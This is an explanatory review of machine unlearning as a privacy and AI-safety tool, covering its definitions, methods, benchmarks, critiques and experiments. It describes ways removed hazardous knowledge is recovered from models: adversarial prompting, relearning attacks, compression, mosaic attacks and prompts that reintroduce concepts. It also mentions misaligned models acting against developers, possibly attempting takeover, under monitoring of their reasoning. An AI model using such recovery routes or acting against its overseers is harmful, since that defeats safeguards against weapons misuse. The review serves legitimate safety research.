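# Critiques and open problems of machine unlearning as an AI safety and policy tool

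## What machine unlearning is and what was expected of it

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for changing a trained AI model so that chosen data or knowledge no longer affects it, while preserving the model's other abilities. The research grew out of privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies delete their personal data. A company can look up and erase a record in a database, but removing that record's influence from a trained model is harder. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions, that determine its behaviour) to fit everyone's data together, so no single parameter holds one person's record.

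The company could delete the whole model. But the model was also trained on data from thousands of other people, and Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, say that requiring this is likely an over-broad reading of Article 17. Lawyers and researchers still dispute whether the article applies to trained models at all. Or the company could remove the person's examples from the training data and train a new model from scratch on what remains. This ends the influence of the deleted examples, but it also throws away all the earlier training and is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models. Batching many people's requests into one run would help, though the company would still have to retrain repeatedly.

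Machine unlearning began as a search for a way to remove the influence of data from a trained model with less computation than retraining it. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang, who coined the term in 2015, imagined systems "capable of forgetting certain data and their lineages, completely and quickly".

### Retraining as the standard

The examples that stand for what the model should lose make up the forget set, and those that stand for what it should keep make up the retain set. Exact unlearning guarantees the same result as retraining without the forget set. "The same result" needs some care here, since training involves chance: the order in which examples arrive differs from run to run, and two runs on identical data end with slightly different parameters. The formal definitions therefore compare probabilities. In the version that *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), the report on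 a NeurIPS competition, uses to compare methods, an unlearning procedure meets the standard $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ if, for every set $R$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\text{retrained model} \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{unlearned model} \in R] + \delta$$

and the same holds with the two models swapped. If both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are zero, the unlearning is exact. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, no outcome can be more than about 11% likelier under one procedure than under the other. Approximate unlearning only aims to come close in this way.

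The best-known exact method, SISA, splits the training data into shards, trains a separate sub-model on each and saves checkpoints along the way. When a deletion request arrives, the developer retrains only the sub-model that was trained on the data. If the forget set includes data from every shard, however, this takes as much computation as full retraining, as *Are we making progress in unlearning?* points out. The combined sub-models may also perform worse than one ordinary model. Developers can't apply SISA to a model that has already been trained in the usual way, such as Meta's Llama 3, and its overhead is prohibitive for large language models (LLMs), according to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey. Nearly all work on LLMs therefore uses approximate methods, most of which come without any proof of how close the approximation is.

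Under the retraining standard, a model that has unlearned an example perfectly may still get that example right. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, illustrate this with a forget set of two circles and a star, taken from training data that contains plenty of other circles and few other stars. A model retrained without the three shapes still recognises the circles, because it learned about circles from the remaining data, but fails on the star. Successful unlearning has to reproduce both results. A model's score on the forget set therefore cannot show whether unlearning succeeded unless one knows how the retrained model would have scored.

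### From deleting data to removing knowledge

That standard roughly suits a person who wants their records removed from a model, but it is much less useful to a developer who worries that a model could help someone build a weapon. By the early 2020s researchers had begun to apply the term "unlearning" to this kind of goal too, including the removal of toxic language, hidden backdoors, the Harry Potter books, an artist's style, or knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. In these cases the forget set is only a sample of what the developer wants to remove. If a developer retrained a model without fifty documents on a dangerous pathogen but left five thousand others in the training data, the new model would meet the formal standard for those fifty documents but would still contain knowledge about the pathogen.

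Eleven years after Cao and Yang, researchers disagree about which of the two goals should be called "unlearning". Triantafillou and colleagues would use "untraining" for undoing the effect of the specific examples in the forget set. They would use "unlearning" for generalising from those examples to the whole behaviour or concept behind them, so that the result resembles a model that never saw any instance of it. They concede that in practice nobody may be able to list every instance. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, draw much the same distinction but would reserve "machine unlearning" for the deletion of a precisely specified dataset and call the rest suppression, editing or alignment.

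Cooper and colleagues distinguish removal from suppression, a distinction that matters more for policy. Removal ends the influence of specific training data on a model's parameters. For instance, a developer might drop every page of one web domain from the training data and train a new model, so that those pages cannot have affected its parameters. Suppression makes certain outputs less likely, whether or not the knowledge behind them is gone. For example, a filter on an image generator can block pictures resembling Spiderman without changing the model. Developers can also suppress outputs by training the model further. Most unlearning methods for generative AI suppress outputs, and Cooper and colleagues think they have more in common with alignment techniques (training a model to behave as its developers intend) than with forgetting.

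### The task as Liu and colleagues define it

*Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), accepted by *Nature Machine Intelligence*, gives the fullest statement of the hopes for unlearning in language models. It defines the task as efficiently and effectively eliminating the influence of specific "unlearning targets" and removing the associated model capabilities, while preserving performance on everything else. A target may be a set of data points or a concept. Liu, Yao and colleagues consider removing data influence more important for intellectual property and removing capabilities more important for safety.

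They then give a formula that covers much of the work in the field:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_f)\in D_f}\big[\ell(y_f \mid x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell(y \mid x;\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, which the developer adjusts to minimize the whole expression. The loss $\ell(y \mid x;\theta)$ measures how badly the model predicts the response $y$ to the input $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The left-hand term averages the loss over the forget set $D_f$, which pairs each input $x$ with a replacement answer $y_f$ that the developer wants after unlearning. Reducing this term trains the model to give those answers. The right-hand term averages the loss over the retain set $D_r$, which has the ordinary correct answers, and keeps the model competent on other inputs.

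The weight $\lambda \geq 0$ controls how strongly training protects the model's general ability. Raising it tends to reduce the damage to other abilities but risks leaving the unwanted knowledge in place. A developer who has no retain set has to set $\lambda$ to zero.

Developers must choose the replacement answer themselves, because the training data contains no "correct" response for a model that has forgotten something. In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to make a model forget Harry Potter by replacing the books' vocabulary with generic words, so that "Quidditch" became "Skyball". Liu and colleagues object that this blurs the line between forgetting and making things up. Other researchers trained models to reply "I don't know", which is cleaner, but the model can start refusing unrelated questions too, so often that it becomes unpleasant to use.

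This set-up differs from the retraining standard in two ways. First, the formula contains no retrained model, so a developer can reduce it to a very low value without learning how close the result is to retraining. Second, the forget set need not come from the training data. Developers may write it themselves to represent a concept. If the model never trained on those texts, leaving them out of retraining changes nothing, and the comparison with retraining is meaningless.

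### Three methods and two tests

Gradient ascent is the simplest method and needs no replacement answer. Ordinary training changes the parameters to lower the loss on each example, whereas gradient ascent changes them to raise the loss on the forget set, so the model gets worse at producing the original answers. However, the loss has no upper limit, and the whole model can collapse if the settings are badly chosen.

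Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adapts a technique for training models on pairs of better and worse answers. It uses only the worse answers, which it takes from the forget set, and trains the model to give them a lower probability than the original model did, with updates that shrink as the gap between the two probabilities grows. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), which introduced the method, reported that models trained with it produced more sensible text than those trained with gradient ascent, whose outputs were often gibberish.

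Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. It trains the model so that activations on hazardous text are close to random noise, while a second term in the loss keeps activations on harmless text near their original values.

RMU appeared in 2024 together with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Researchers run the test before and after unlearning, and count a drop in accuracy as success if the model still does well on general questions. This evaluation doesn't use a forget set drawn from the training data or a retrained model.

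TOFU, another widely used test, measures something closer to the original problem. Its makers invented a set of authors, wrote biographical questions and answers about them, and fine-tuned a model on these (that is, trained an existing model a little further). Since the authors do not exist, they cannot have appeared in the model's earlier training data, and a researcher can build the ideal comparison with little compute by fine-tuning another copy of the original model without the authors to be forgotten. The main score, "forget quality", comes from a statistical test comparing how strongly the unlearned model and the comparison model favour correct answers over incorrect ones. NPO was the first method to get reasonable results on TOFU when forgetting half of the data; earlier methods had struggled with a tenth. Yoon and colleagues complain that several later studies used TOFU's questions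 without the comparison model, which turns TOFU into another test of whether the model withholds an answer.

They don't count any of the three methods as deleting data. They class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression, and RMU as "obfuscation" because it makes the model unreliable on certain inputs without making it behave like a retrained one. Sample outputs in the paper by Liu and colleagues support this for NPO. When asked to name an invented author born in New York City on 1 March 1936, a model treated with NPO answered "John Smith" and added a stray fragment of a word. When given passages from news articles and Harry Potter to continue, it produced little but commas. A model that had never read the passages would surely have written some sort of prose.

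### What Liu and colleagues found wanting

Their first complaint was about scope. Researchers rarely specified how far the forgetting should extend, which is hard to decide because facts imply one another. To make a model forget economics but keep econometrics, for example, someone has to decide which questions belong to each field before applying any algorithm.

Researchers testing unlearning on a large language model usually have no retrained model to compare it with. Retraining one for a test costs too much, and even with the money, a developer may be unable to find every relevant document in the training data. TOFU avoids these problems by using invented people and a small fine-tuning run, but it provides little evidence about removing knowledge that a model has picked up from thousands of sources during its main training. Liu and colleagues report one method that closely matched retrained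 models across many tasks, on models with up to more than 200 billion parameters. It detects prompts about the forbidden subject and corrupts them before the model processes them, leaving the parameters unchanged. If closeness to retraining is judged by outputs, this method counts as a success, although it removes no knowledge from the model.

The tests were also weak. Liu and colleagues' table of earlier work includes one study that did not check whether its model forgot anything and another that did not check what its model retained. Other researchers had already recovered supposedly forgotten information from models, and unlearning with English examples did not reliably carry over to other languages. Privacy researchers often use membership inference, which tries to detect whether a given text was in the training data, but the available versions work poorly on LLMs. Thaker, Hu and colleagues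 (2024) later examined the benchmarks in *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* and found that they overstate what the methods achieve.

Liu and colleagues turned these complaints into three demands. Generality means that a method should work for different kinds of targets and data, and for models the developer can only query as well as those whose parameters it can inspect. Authenticity means that the method should remove both the data's influence and the capability, and that the removal should hold up under many kinds of tests, including hostile ones. Precision means that the method should have a defined scope and leave performance outside it intact. Authenticity is the hardest of the three to meet because the field's main methods suppress what they are supposed to remove.

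Even so, they envisioned unlearning as a "pivotal element" in managing language models over their life cycle, and as an alternative where a regulator might otherwise order a company to destroy a model trained on unlawfully obtained data. They also proposed it as a cheaper route to alignment. The standard approach needs people to write or rate good answers, which is expensive, while examples of bad answers cost almost nothing to collect from user reports and internal testing. These hopes had also reached policymakers. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, prepared for the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, said that unlearning can help remove capabilities that would aid people in making explosives or biological and chemical weapons, or in carrying out cyberattacks.

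Three other papers from the same twelve months were less optimistic. In June 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues argued in *UnUnlearning* that a user can bring removed knowledge back into a model through the prompt. In December 2024, Cooper and colleagues described five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do, in a paper that later appeared in the position paper track of NeurIPS 2025. In January 2025, Fazl Barez and colleagues described in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* why it is difficult to use unlearning to control dual-use knowledge, which serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. Shumailov also co-wrote the paper by Cooper and colleagues, and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford co-wrote both that paper and Liu's. The papers share concerns, above all about scope and about knowledge that survives the procedure. But Liu and colleagues thought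 that better methods and tests could make unlearning a foundation of trustworthy AI, while Cooper and colleagues doubted that it would ever deliver full compliance with the law.

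## Arguments about what unlearning cannot do even in principle

Some objections to unlearning would hold even if the current methods and tests had no faults. The best known, from *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024), rests on in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in the prompt without any change to its parameters. The paper covers unlearning for content regulation, where a developer wants a model to be unable to do some particular thing, but not deletion for privacy.

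### Putting deleted knowledge back through the prompt

Their example is a toy world of animals with six basic facts, which they call axioms: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. Three concepts are built from these:

- cat = ear + eye + tail
- tiger = cat + big + striped
- zebra = big + striped + gallops

Suppose a developer wants to stop a model from reasoning about tigers and deletes the concept perfectly. The model still has the concepts that define a tiger, because it needs "ear", "eye" and "tail" for cats, and "big" and "striped" for zebras. A user can then write in the prompt that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. Any made-up name would work in place of "tiger". The developer could also delete "striped", but then the model would fail on zebras, which the developer didn't want to restrict.

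Shumailov and colleagues put the claim in general form. Let $M$ be the original model, $\hat{X}$ the forbidden material and $\hat{M}$ the model after unlearning. An adversary can find a prompt such that

$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X})$$

With a suitable prompt, the unlearned model gives about the same answers on the forbidden material as the original model gave without one. This is called "ununlearning", and the term also covers knowledge that the model never learned.

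The formula is informal and sets no limit on the length of the prompt. If the prompt may contain all of the deleted text, almost any capable model will trivially satisfy the formula. The claim is worrying only if a short or easily found prompt restores much more than it contains.

Better algorithms would not solve the problem. The standard for exact unlearning is a model retrained without any text about tigers, but that model has still been trained on text about cats and zebras, so the same prompt works on it. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that no unlearning method could do better than never training the model on the forbidden knowledge.

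Removing knowledge from a model does not stop it from using the same information in a prompt, but suppression can make it respond badly to the subject even then. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered hazardous documents out of the training data, so its models never learned the material. The models resisted information in the prompt better after circuit-breaking, a kind of further training related to RMU, was added. A developer who wants this resistance can therefore do better than retraining without the data.

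*UnUnlearning* reports no experiment. It also grants that some tasks are not perfectly solvable from a description, a limit that matters more than its animal example suggests. In that example, the definition contains everything there is to know about tigers. A real model that had never read about tigers could not work out from "big, striped cat" where they live or how long their pregnancies last. The argument is therefore weak for facts like these, which don't follow from anything else the model retains, though it is strong for knowledge that does.

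Shumailov and colleagues infer that developers also need content filtering, which blocks prompts that reintroduce forbidden knowledge and responses that use it. Developers would have to keep filtering for as long as people use the model. The researchers expect filtering to be inadequate too, because whether a query is harmful often depends on its context. Developers could instead teach the model explicitly that certain subjects are off limits, but they would have to foresee the harmful uses. Users may also get around the ban with a "mosaic attack", in which they ask for harmless-looking pieces and assemble the answer themselves. A refusal can also reveal information, because a user who is denied one recipe out of many learns which one is worth pursuing.

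System-level filters are mostly unavailable as a remedy for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Cooper and colleagues point out that such a model cannot come with these filters. Whoever builds a product on it has to add them, and someone with bad intentions will not do so.

### Does the user already have to know?

A user has to know what a tiger is before defining one in a prompt. If that holds in general, ununlearning helps only people who already have the missing knowledge, and unlearning may still hinder novices. That would be a major benefit. The since-rescinded US executive order on AI was concerned with models that substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An unlearned model might not lower that barrier, even if experts could easily restore its knowledge.

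Cooper and colleagues describe a case where this reply fails. A user has obtained a recipe for a toxic molecule elsewhere but cannot understand it. The model explains the difficult points in detail, using general chemistry knowledge that the developer had good reason to keep. In another version, the user lacks only one innocuous detail, such as a single chemical reaction, and the model supplies it.

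The case shows that having a text is different from being able to use it, but not how much difference the model makes. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the user might have found the same help with an ordinary search engine, and they decline to judge whether it would count as "substantial". Answering that would take experiments with real novices.

Users may not need to have the text themselves, because a model with a search tool could find a recipe and read it into its own context. Shumailov and colleagues treat documents that a model can retrieve as part of its knowledge. A recent survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), describes "system-level unlearning", which covers stored context, search indexes, caches and memory as well as parameters, and includes checks that the removal lasts through later use and updates. A company can remove material from its own index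 but not from the public web. Unlearning therefore protects best against novices when the missing information is hard to find as well as hard to derive.

In another setting, no user supplies any information. Fabien Roger (2024), in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, worries partly about misaligned models, which might act against their developers on their own initiative. A model would find a takeover harder without information that is very hard to rediscover from scratch. It could probably work out other information given enough time, but in current systems much of that work would appear in its written reasoning, where people monitoring it could notice. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, similarly propose removing a model's knowledge of its own situation, such as how its developers train and review it.

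This is the best argument for pursuing real removal, and ununlearning does not refute it, but it will not hold indefinitely. Roger thinks that some abilities cannot be unlearned robustly, that there will be more of them as models become more powerful, and that the approach would not restrain a radically superintelligent system. The argument also depends on methods that truly remove information, which neither Roger nor his co-author Aghyad Deeb had found when he wrote.

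### The five mismatches

Cooper and colleagues fit ununlearning into their wider list of five mismatches between aims and methods.

Suppressing outputs does not replace removing training data, because information left in the model's parameters can appear in later outputs or affect other answers. If a law requires a company to remove data from a training set, a method that only makes certain outputs less likely will probably not satisfy it.

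Removing training data does not guarantee that a model will never output it. Suppose a developer deletes every example containing a particular phone number and retrains. The model has still learned from other examples what phone numbers look like, so it may still produce the deleted one. A number produced by chance does little harm, though, unless it comes with the owner's name. The more practical difficulty is deciding what to remove. The developer has to remove enough related examples to keep the model from reproducing the content, without making it lose things nobody objected to.

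A model's outputs depend on what the user types as well as on the model itself. Cooper and colleagues imagine a developer who retrains a model without one person's data but keeps the data of many similar people. A user enters the person's address and demographic details, which may be public. The model combines these with latent information and reveals something sensitive about the person's health. Latent information is what the model can infer from patterns across its training data, even though no single example states it. This case is more serious than the phone number. The user learned something they did not know, so it also counts against the reply that ununlearning only helps people who already have the knowledge.

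A model is also distinct from the uses people make of its outputs. A system that proposes molecules for new drugs cannot determine which are safe to take, so companies run laboratory experiments and clinical trials. Similarly, someone can put a harmless-looking output to a harmful use, and no change to the model's parameters prevents that. This argument is sound, but it applies equally to refusal training, filters and every other safeguard on a model.

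Finally, removing a chosen set of facts may change how a model answers seemingly unrelated questions, and imprecise methods are only part of the cause. Triantafillou and colleagues use the term cross-influence for the difference that training on one example makes to a model's chance of getting another example right. If the forget set has high cross-influence on other examples, even a perfect method will harm the model's predictions on them, because a model retrained without the forget set would also do worse there.

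Defenders of the original definition reply that the phone-number and health cases are not failures under the retraining standard, because a retrained model may produce the same answers from other permitted training data. Yoon and colleagues argue that anyone who wants a guarantee that a model will never give some answer is asking for a content policy. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), which develops exact deletion for models with billions of parameters, cites the warning by Cooper and colleagues and likewise treats exact deletion and control of behaviour as different questions. This reply defends unlearning as a way to delete data but gives up the claim that deletion will make a model safe.

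Cooper and colleagues think it is a mistake to want a model that can do "everything but X". They compare this to computer scientist Ed Felten's "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer". Nobody can build a PC that runs every program except the harmful ones without giving up much of what makes a PC useful. They give the example of a toaster, which can't design a bioweapon but can't do much besides make toast. The comparison is an argument against perfect control, but PCs have benefited from many imperfect security measures.

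### Dual-use knowledge and the list by Barez and colleagues

The review by Barez and colleagues concentrates on safety. They consider unlearning most viable for privacy and legal compliance, because a developer can point to specific data in those cases, and they expect it to be much less useful for controlling what a model can do. Some of their points rest on published studies, while others are speculation.

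They distinguish knowledge, which is typically localised, such as a particular fact, from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge, perhaps from different fields. Each piece may be harmless. A model trained without any text about software exploits might still assemble an exploit from basic programming concepts. This resembles the tiger example, except that the model combines the concepts without a definition from the user. They argue for this possibility but cite no experiment in which a model did it.

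Triantafillou and colleagues observe that a very general capability, such as detecting edges in images, may arise from so many different examples that there is no natural set to leave out of retraining. In that case the retraining standard doesn't define success. Yoon and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which the examples to remove are known but their effect extends beyond them. A model trained, without permission, on another model's worked solutions to mathematics problems might fail on those problems after a supposed unlearning and still be better at mathematics in general because of them. True unlearning would also remove that improvement, to the extent that a retrained model would lack it.

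Dual-use knowledge is a problem for unlearning even when a developer knows exactly where it came from. Details of a software vulnerability help both the people who have to fix it and the people who want to exploit it. Unlearning produces one set of parameters, so the security engineer and the attacker get the same answer. Barez and colleagues therefore call for access controls that depend on context. A developer could offer several versions of a model with different knowledge, as Roger also suggests, but would then have to establish who the customers are to decide who gets which version. Roger doubts that this is possible for most public services, since a company can almost never tell whether an account belongs to a student or a professional hacker.

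One argument is that removing knowledge because it can be misused also removes its legitimate uses. This argument rests on how knowledge is used in the world and doesn't need experimental support. It is strongest for subjects such as general chemistry or programming, which have many legitimate uses. It is weaker for narrow details that few people need, which a developer may reasonably decide to remove despite the loss.

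Removal could also create blind spots in a model's own safety behaviour. A model that no longer understands security vulnerabilities may fail to recognise and avoid them in new contexts. Barez and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Longpre and colleagues in support, but they cite no test of this particular example. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* by Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) adds some further support, citing 2025 research which argues that filtering undesirable examples out of the training data leaves the model with poorer internal representations of that content, making it harder to control later. The concern is plausible, but the size of the effect for dangerous knowledge is uncertain.

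Deletion requests arrive one after another, and if an approximate unlearning method slightly reduces performance each time, the damage compounds. If a model lost 1% of its remaining performance in each round, it would have about 37% left after 100 rounds. Barez and colleagues cite several studies on sequential changes to models, at least one of which concerns model editing, which aims to replace facts rather than remove them. The mechanism is plausible, but it is not a limit in principle. Developers can handle requests in batches, and full retraining avoids the accumulated damage because it starts afresh.

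Their most speculative claims concern conflicts with other safeguards. After losing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, they write, models "may develop new synthesis pathways that are harder to detect". They cite no study for this, and it is hard to see how it could literally happen, since the usual unlearning methods do not teach a model any chemistry. A milder version is more plausible. When gradient ascent and NPO make particular answers less probable, other answers must become more probable. Triantafillou and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which the probability shifted to related answers that still contained the unwanted knowledge. Suppressing a model's usual answer could conceivably lead it to give a less familiar synthesis route that it already knew. That remains a conjecture, because the experiment showed the model paraphrasing the unwanted knowledge,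 not giving a different route.

Barez and colleagues likewise give no evidence when they suggest that repeated cycles of unlearning and retraining may make a model resistant to further changes, or that a safeguard in one domain may open vulnerabilities in another. They do cite a study by Lo and colleagues for the claim that models may develop compensatory behaviours after losing a capability, and they cite the same study as evidence that models relearn what developers removed.

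They also warn that combining several safety techniques can compound the loss of performance. This warning applies to the more recent defence of unlearning, which recommends combining techniques. Siddiqui and colleagues, including Eleni Triantafillou, who also co-wrote *UnUnlearning*, concede that dual-use knowledge is a problem and that models can derive harmful information from benign data. They see unlearning as one tool among several, alongside control of training data and filters on the finished system, and think developers can make significant progress without perfect control.

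Unlearning does have an advantage over data filtering in this scheme. Filtering works only if the developer finds nearly every document that contributes to a capability, whereas unlearning can start from a few examples and, if it generalises well, also affect what the model learned from the rest. But Siddiqui and colleagues suspect that restricting models' capabilities causes most of the performance loss from safety training. If they are right, adding unlearning to the other layers would reduce performance, and a developer would need to know how much protection it adds.

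## What experiments on unlearned models show

Researchers can measure how much protection unlearning adds, at least on small models. They have tested whether unlearned knowledge is gone or only hidden, whether text in the prompt brings it back, and how much harmless knowledge unlearning also removes. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) examined all three questions with WMDP++, an extension of the WMDP test.

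They applied five methods to two open-weight models, Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B. The methods were RMU; NPO; simNPO, which drops NPO's comparison with the original model; ELM, which trains a model to avoid words that would mark it as an expert; and OrthoGrad, which tries to change the parameters only in directions that leave the retain set unaffected. For each method they recorded a worst-case recovery score, which is the highest accuracy on hazardous questions achieved by any of several adversarial prompting techniques.

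They also added 100 safe "boundary" questions in each field, on subjects close to the hazardous ones. Researchers usually check for side effects with MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects. Few of its questions are about microbiology or computer security, so a model can lose much of its knowledge of these fields with little effect on its overall score.

These are the main results for biology, in per cent. Guessing at random would score 25%.

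| Model and method | Hazardous questions | Worst-case recovery | General knowledge (MMLU) | Boundary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 69 | – | 60 | 100 |
| with RMU | 25 | 28 | 40 | 26 |
| with ELM | 33 | 49 | 54 | 48 |
| with NPO | 29 | 54 | 49 | 36 |
| with simNPO | 26 | 60 | 37 | 29 |
| with OrthoGrad | 27 | 62 | 54 | 38 |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 66 | – | 59 | 98 |
| with RMU | 32 | 36 | 58 | 47 |

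RMU and simNPO looked equally good on Llama in the ordinary test. Under adversarial prompting, the simNPO model regained about four-fifths of the accuracy it had lost in unlearning, while the RMU model regained almost none.

Most of the high recovery scores required access to the model's parameters. Without it, the OrthoGrad model stayed at about 25%. Unlearning may therefore protect a closed model better than the worst-case column suggests. There are exceptions, such as Zephyr treated with ELM, which went from 27% to 54% without parameter access.

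### Did RMU remove the knowledge or damage the model?

RMU may have actually removed hazardous knowledge from Llama, which would be a rare result, but the model also fell to chance on the boundary questions and lost more than half of its above-chance score on general knowledge. Its score on high-school and college biology dropped from 75% to 38%. In cybersecurity, RMU reduced the general-knowledge score to 23%, so the low recovery score there (27%) is very weak evidence of removal, because a model that has lost its general knowledge of a field would also fail the hazardous questions.

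The score on hazardous questions is itself suspiciously low. *Deep Ignorance* reports that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so an otherwise intact model that had never read the hazardous material might do much better than 25%. This also complicates the recovery scores, because a rise from 26% to 50% could partly reflect a regained ability to guess well, though a rise to 60% is harder to explain that way.

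RMU did much less damage to Zephyr than to Llama. General knowledge fell by only a point, and worst-case recovery was still 36%. Diamant and colleagues used the parameters that RMU's creators released for Zephyr but tuned the method themselves for Llama, so poor tuning may explain some of the damage there. But even on Zephyr, boundary accuracy fell from 98% to 47%.

The boundary questions also have weaknesses. GPT-5.2 wrote them, and a human expert checked only the cybersecurity set. They were meant to be at PhD level, but Llama-3-8B answered every biology question correctly despite scoring 75% on high-school and college biology, so the wrong options were probably easy to rule out. With 100 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points, which is precise enough to establish a fall of 51 points but not to rank methods with similar scores. The worst-case score also leaves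 out the plain prompt, so simNPO on Zephyr has a "worst case" of 41% even though the model scored 46% with that prompt.

### What further training brings back

A model that resists adversarial prompts may still contain the knowledge. Further training is a harder test, but training a model on the forget set could teach it the material again. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used a design by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger that reduces this problem. They divided a set of facts into two parts that revealed as little as possible about each other, made the model unlearn the whole set, then trained it on one part (80% of the facts) and tested it on the other (20%).

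RMU cut the biology score of Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the model in WMDP++, from 64% to 27%, but further training brought it back to 50%. Meanwhile, its general knowledge score fell from 65% to 46%. In this experiment, RMU damaged the model and still left much of the hazardous knowledge in place. The same is probably true of the Llama model in WMDP++, although Diamant and colleagues did not test it with further training.

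Models can recover unlearned information without training on data about the same subject. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, made models forget ten of TOFU's invented authors, trained them further on harmless data, and tested whether they would again give an author's full name when asked. Training on other questions about the same authors did little to restore the names, even though the training text contained them. Training on questions that asked for different authors' names in the same sentence form as the test was much more effective. Training on one invented person's name can't teach a model another's, so the forgotten names must have remained in the parameters. The result also suggests that unlearning had partly suppressed a form of answer. Rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning made the names harder to recover.

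*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) classifies forgetting by whether further training can reverse it and whether it harms the model's other abilities. One variant of gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the forget set from 79% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings, and brief training on that set restored it to about 77%. Training on unrelated data also improved performance, though more slowly.

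Xu and colleagues also tested long series of deletion requests, where Barez and colleagues expected damage to accumulate. Some models' performance collapsed on everything, then recovered almost completely after further training. With more aggressive settings, the collapse was permanent. Xu and colleagues found only one case that looked like permanent forgetting without wider damage.

An experiment by Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, helps explain why tests of a model's answers can mislead. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical, so it appeared to have unlearned Korean perfectly. Yet when they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. The same happened with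 multiplication and division.

### Compression

Developers often save memory by storing a model's parameters less precisely, for example with 4 bits each. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, cite an earlier study in which this restored up to 83% of the unlearned knowledge. They explain that unlearning changes billions of parameters by only around a millionth each. In the model they analyse, the closest 4-bit values are about 0.0008 apart, so rounding to them should erase the changes.

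Their own results are much milder. Gradient ascent reduced Llama-3.1-8B's biology score from 76% to 26%, and compression raised it to only 31%. If rounding had erased every change, the score would have returned to roughly 76%. So much of the unlearning may have survived because even a tiny change can matter when a parameter is close to a rounding boundary.

Many of the measured differences were close to zero, and in some cases compression lowered the score further. The largest rise was 13 points, for a Qwen model treated with simNPO and tested on cybersecurity. Compression can weaken unlearning, but it does not do so reliably.

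Sadhu and colleagues propose changing only a small part of the network and making those changes large enough to survive rounding. Compression did not raise the score in any of their eight main tests of this method. However, the forgetting was often modest. Before compression, the Llama model still scored 43% in biology, and the Qwen model scored 62%, down from 80%.

### When the prompt contains the answer

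According to the ununlearning argument, a model can use deleted knowledge again once the prompt supplies it. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of this by asking models about TOFU's invented authors with the correct answer included in the prompt. A second AI model graded the replies from 0 to 1.

All six unlearning methods made the models worse at this. After RMU, Gemma-2B-IT scored 0.00 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.05, and Gemma's sample replies were strings of repeated fragments. NPO did less damage, with scores of 0.81 and 0.84, but its models sometimes contradicted the prompt. When the prompt said an author grew up in Karachi, Gemma replied that she grew up in Tokyo.

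Peng and colleagues consider this a defect, because a person whose records a company has deleted may later paste those records into a prompt and want help with them. They add a term to the training loss:

$$\lambda_c\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{unlearned}}(\cdot \mid q,c)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid q,c)\big)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $c$ is the text containing the answer, and $\lambda_c$ is the term's weight. KL measures how far the unlearned model's probabilities for its reply are from the original model's, so training penalises the unlearned model for replying differently when the answer is in the prompt. With this term, the RMU models scored 0.99 and 0.97 with the answer supplied, and still only 0.01 without it.

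These results complicate the ununlearning argument, which applies to a model that has lost the knowledge but is otherwise intact. Standard methods often prevent ununlearning because they impair how the model handles the whole subject, and repairing that damage makes ununlearning possible again.

*Deep Ignorance* supports this reading. Its filtered models, which come closer to the ideal of retraining, did well on 1,000 biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit-breaking adds resistance, but that resistance did not hold once the researchers had also trained the models further on hazardous text.

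An unlearned model's ability to use supplied text could also help with dual-use knowledge. A company running a closed model could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material. If the company could tell a security engineer from an attacker, the two would then get different answers from the same model.

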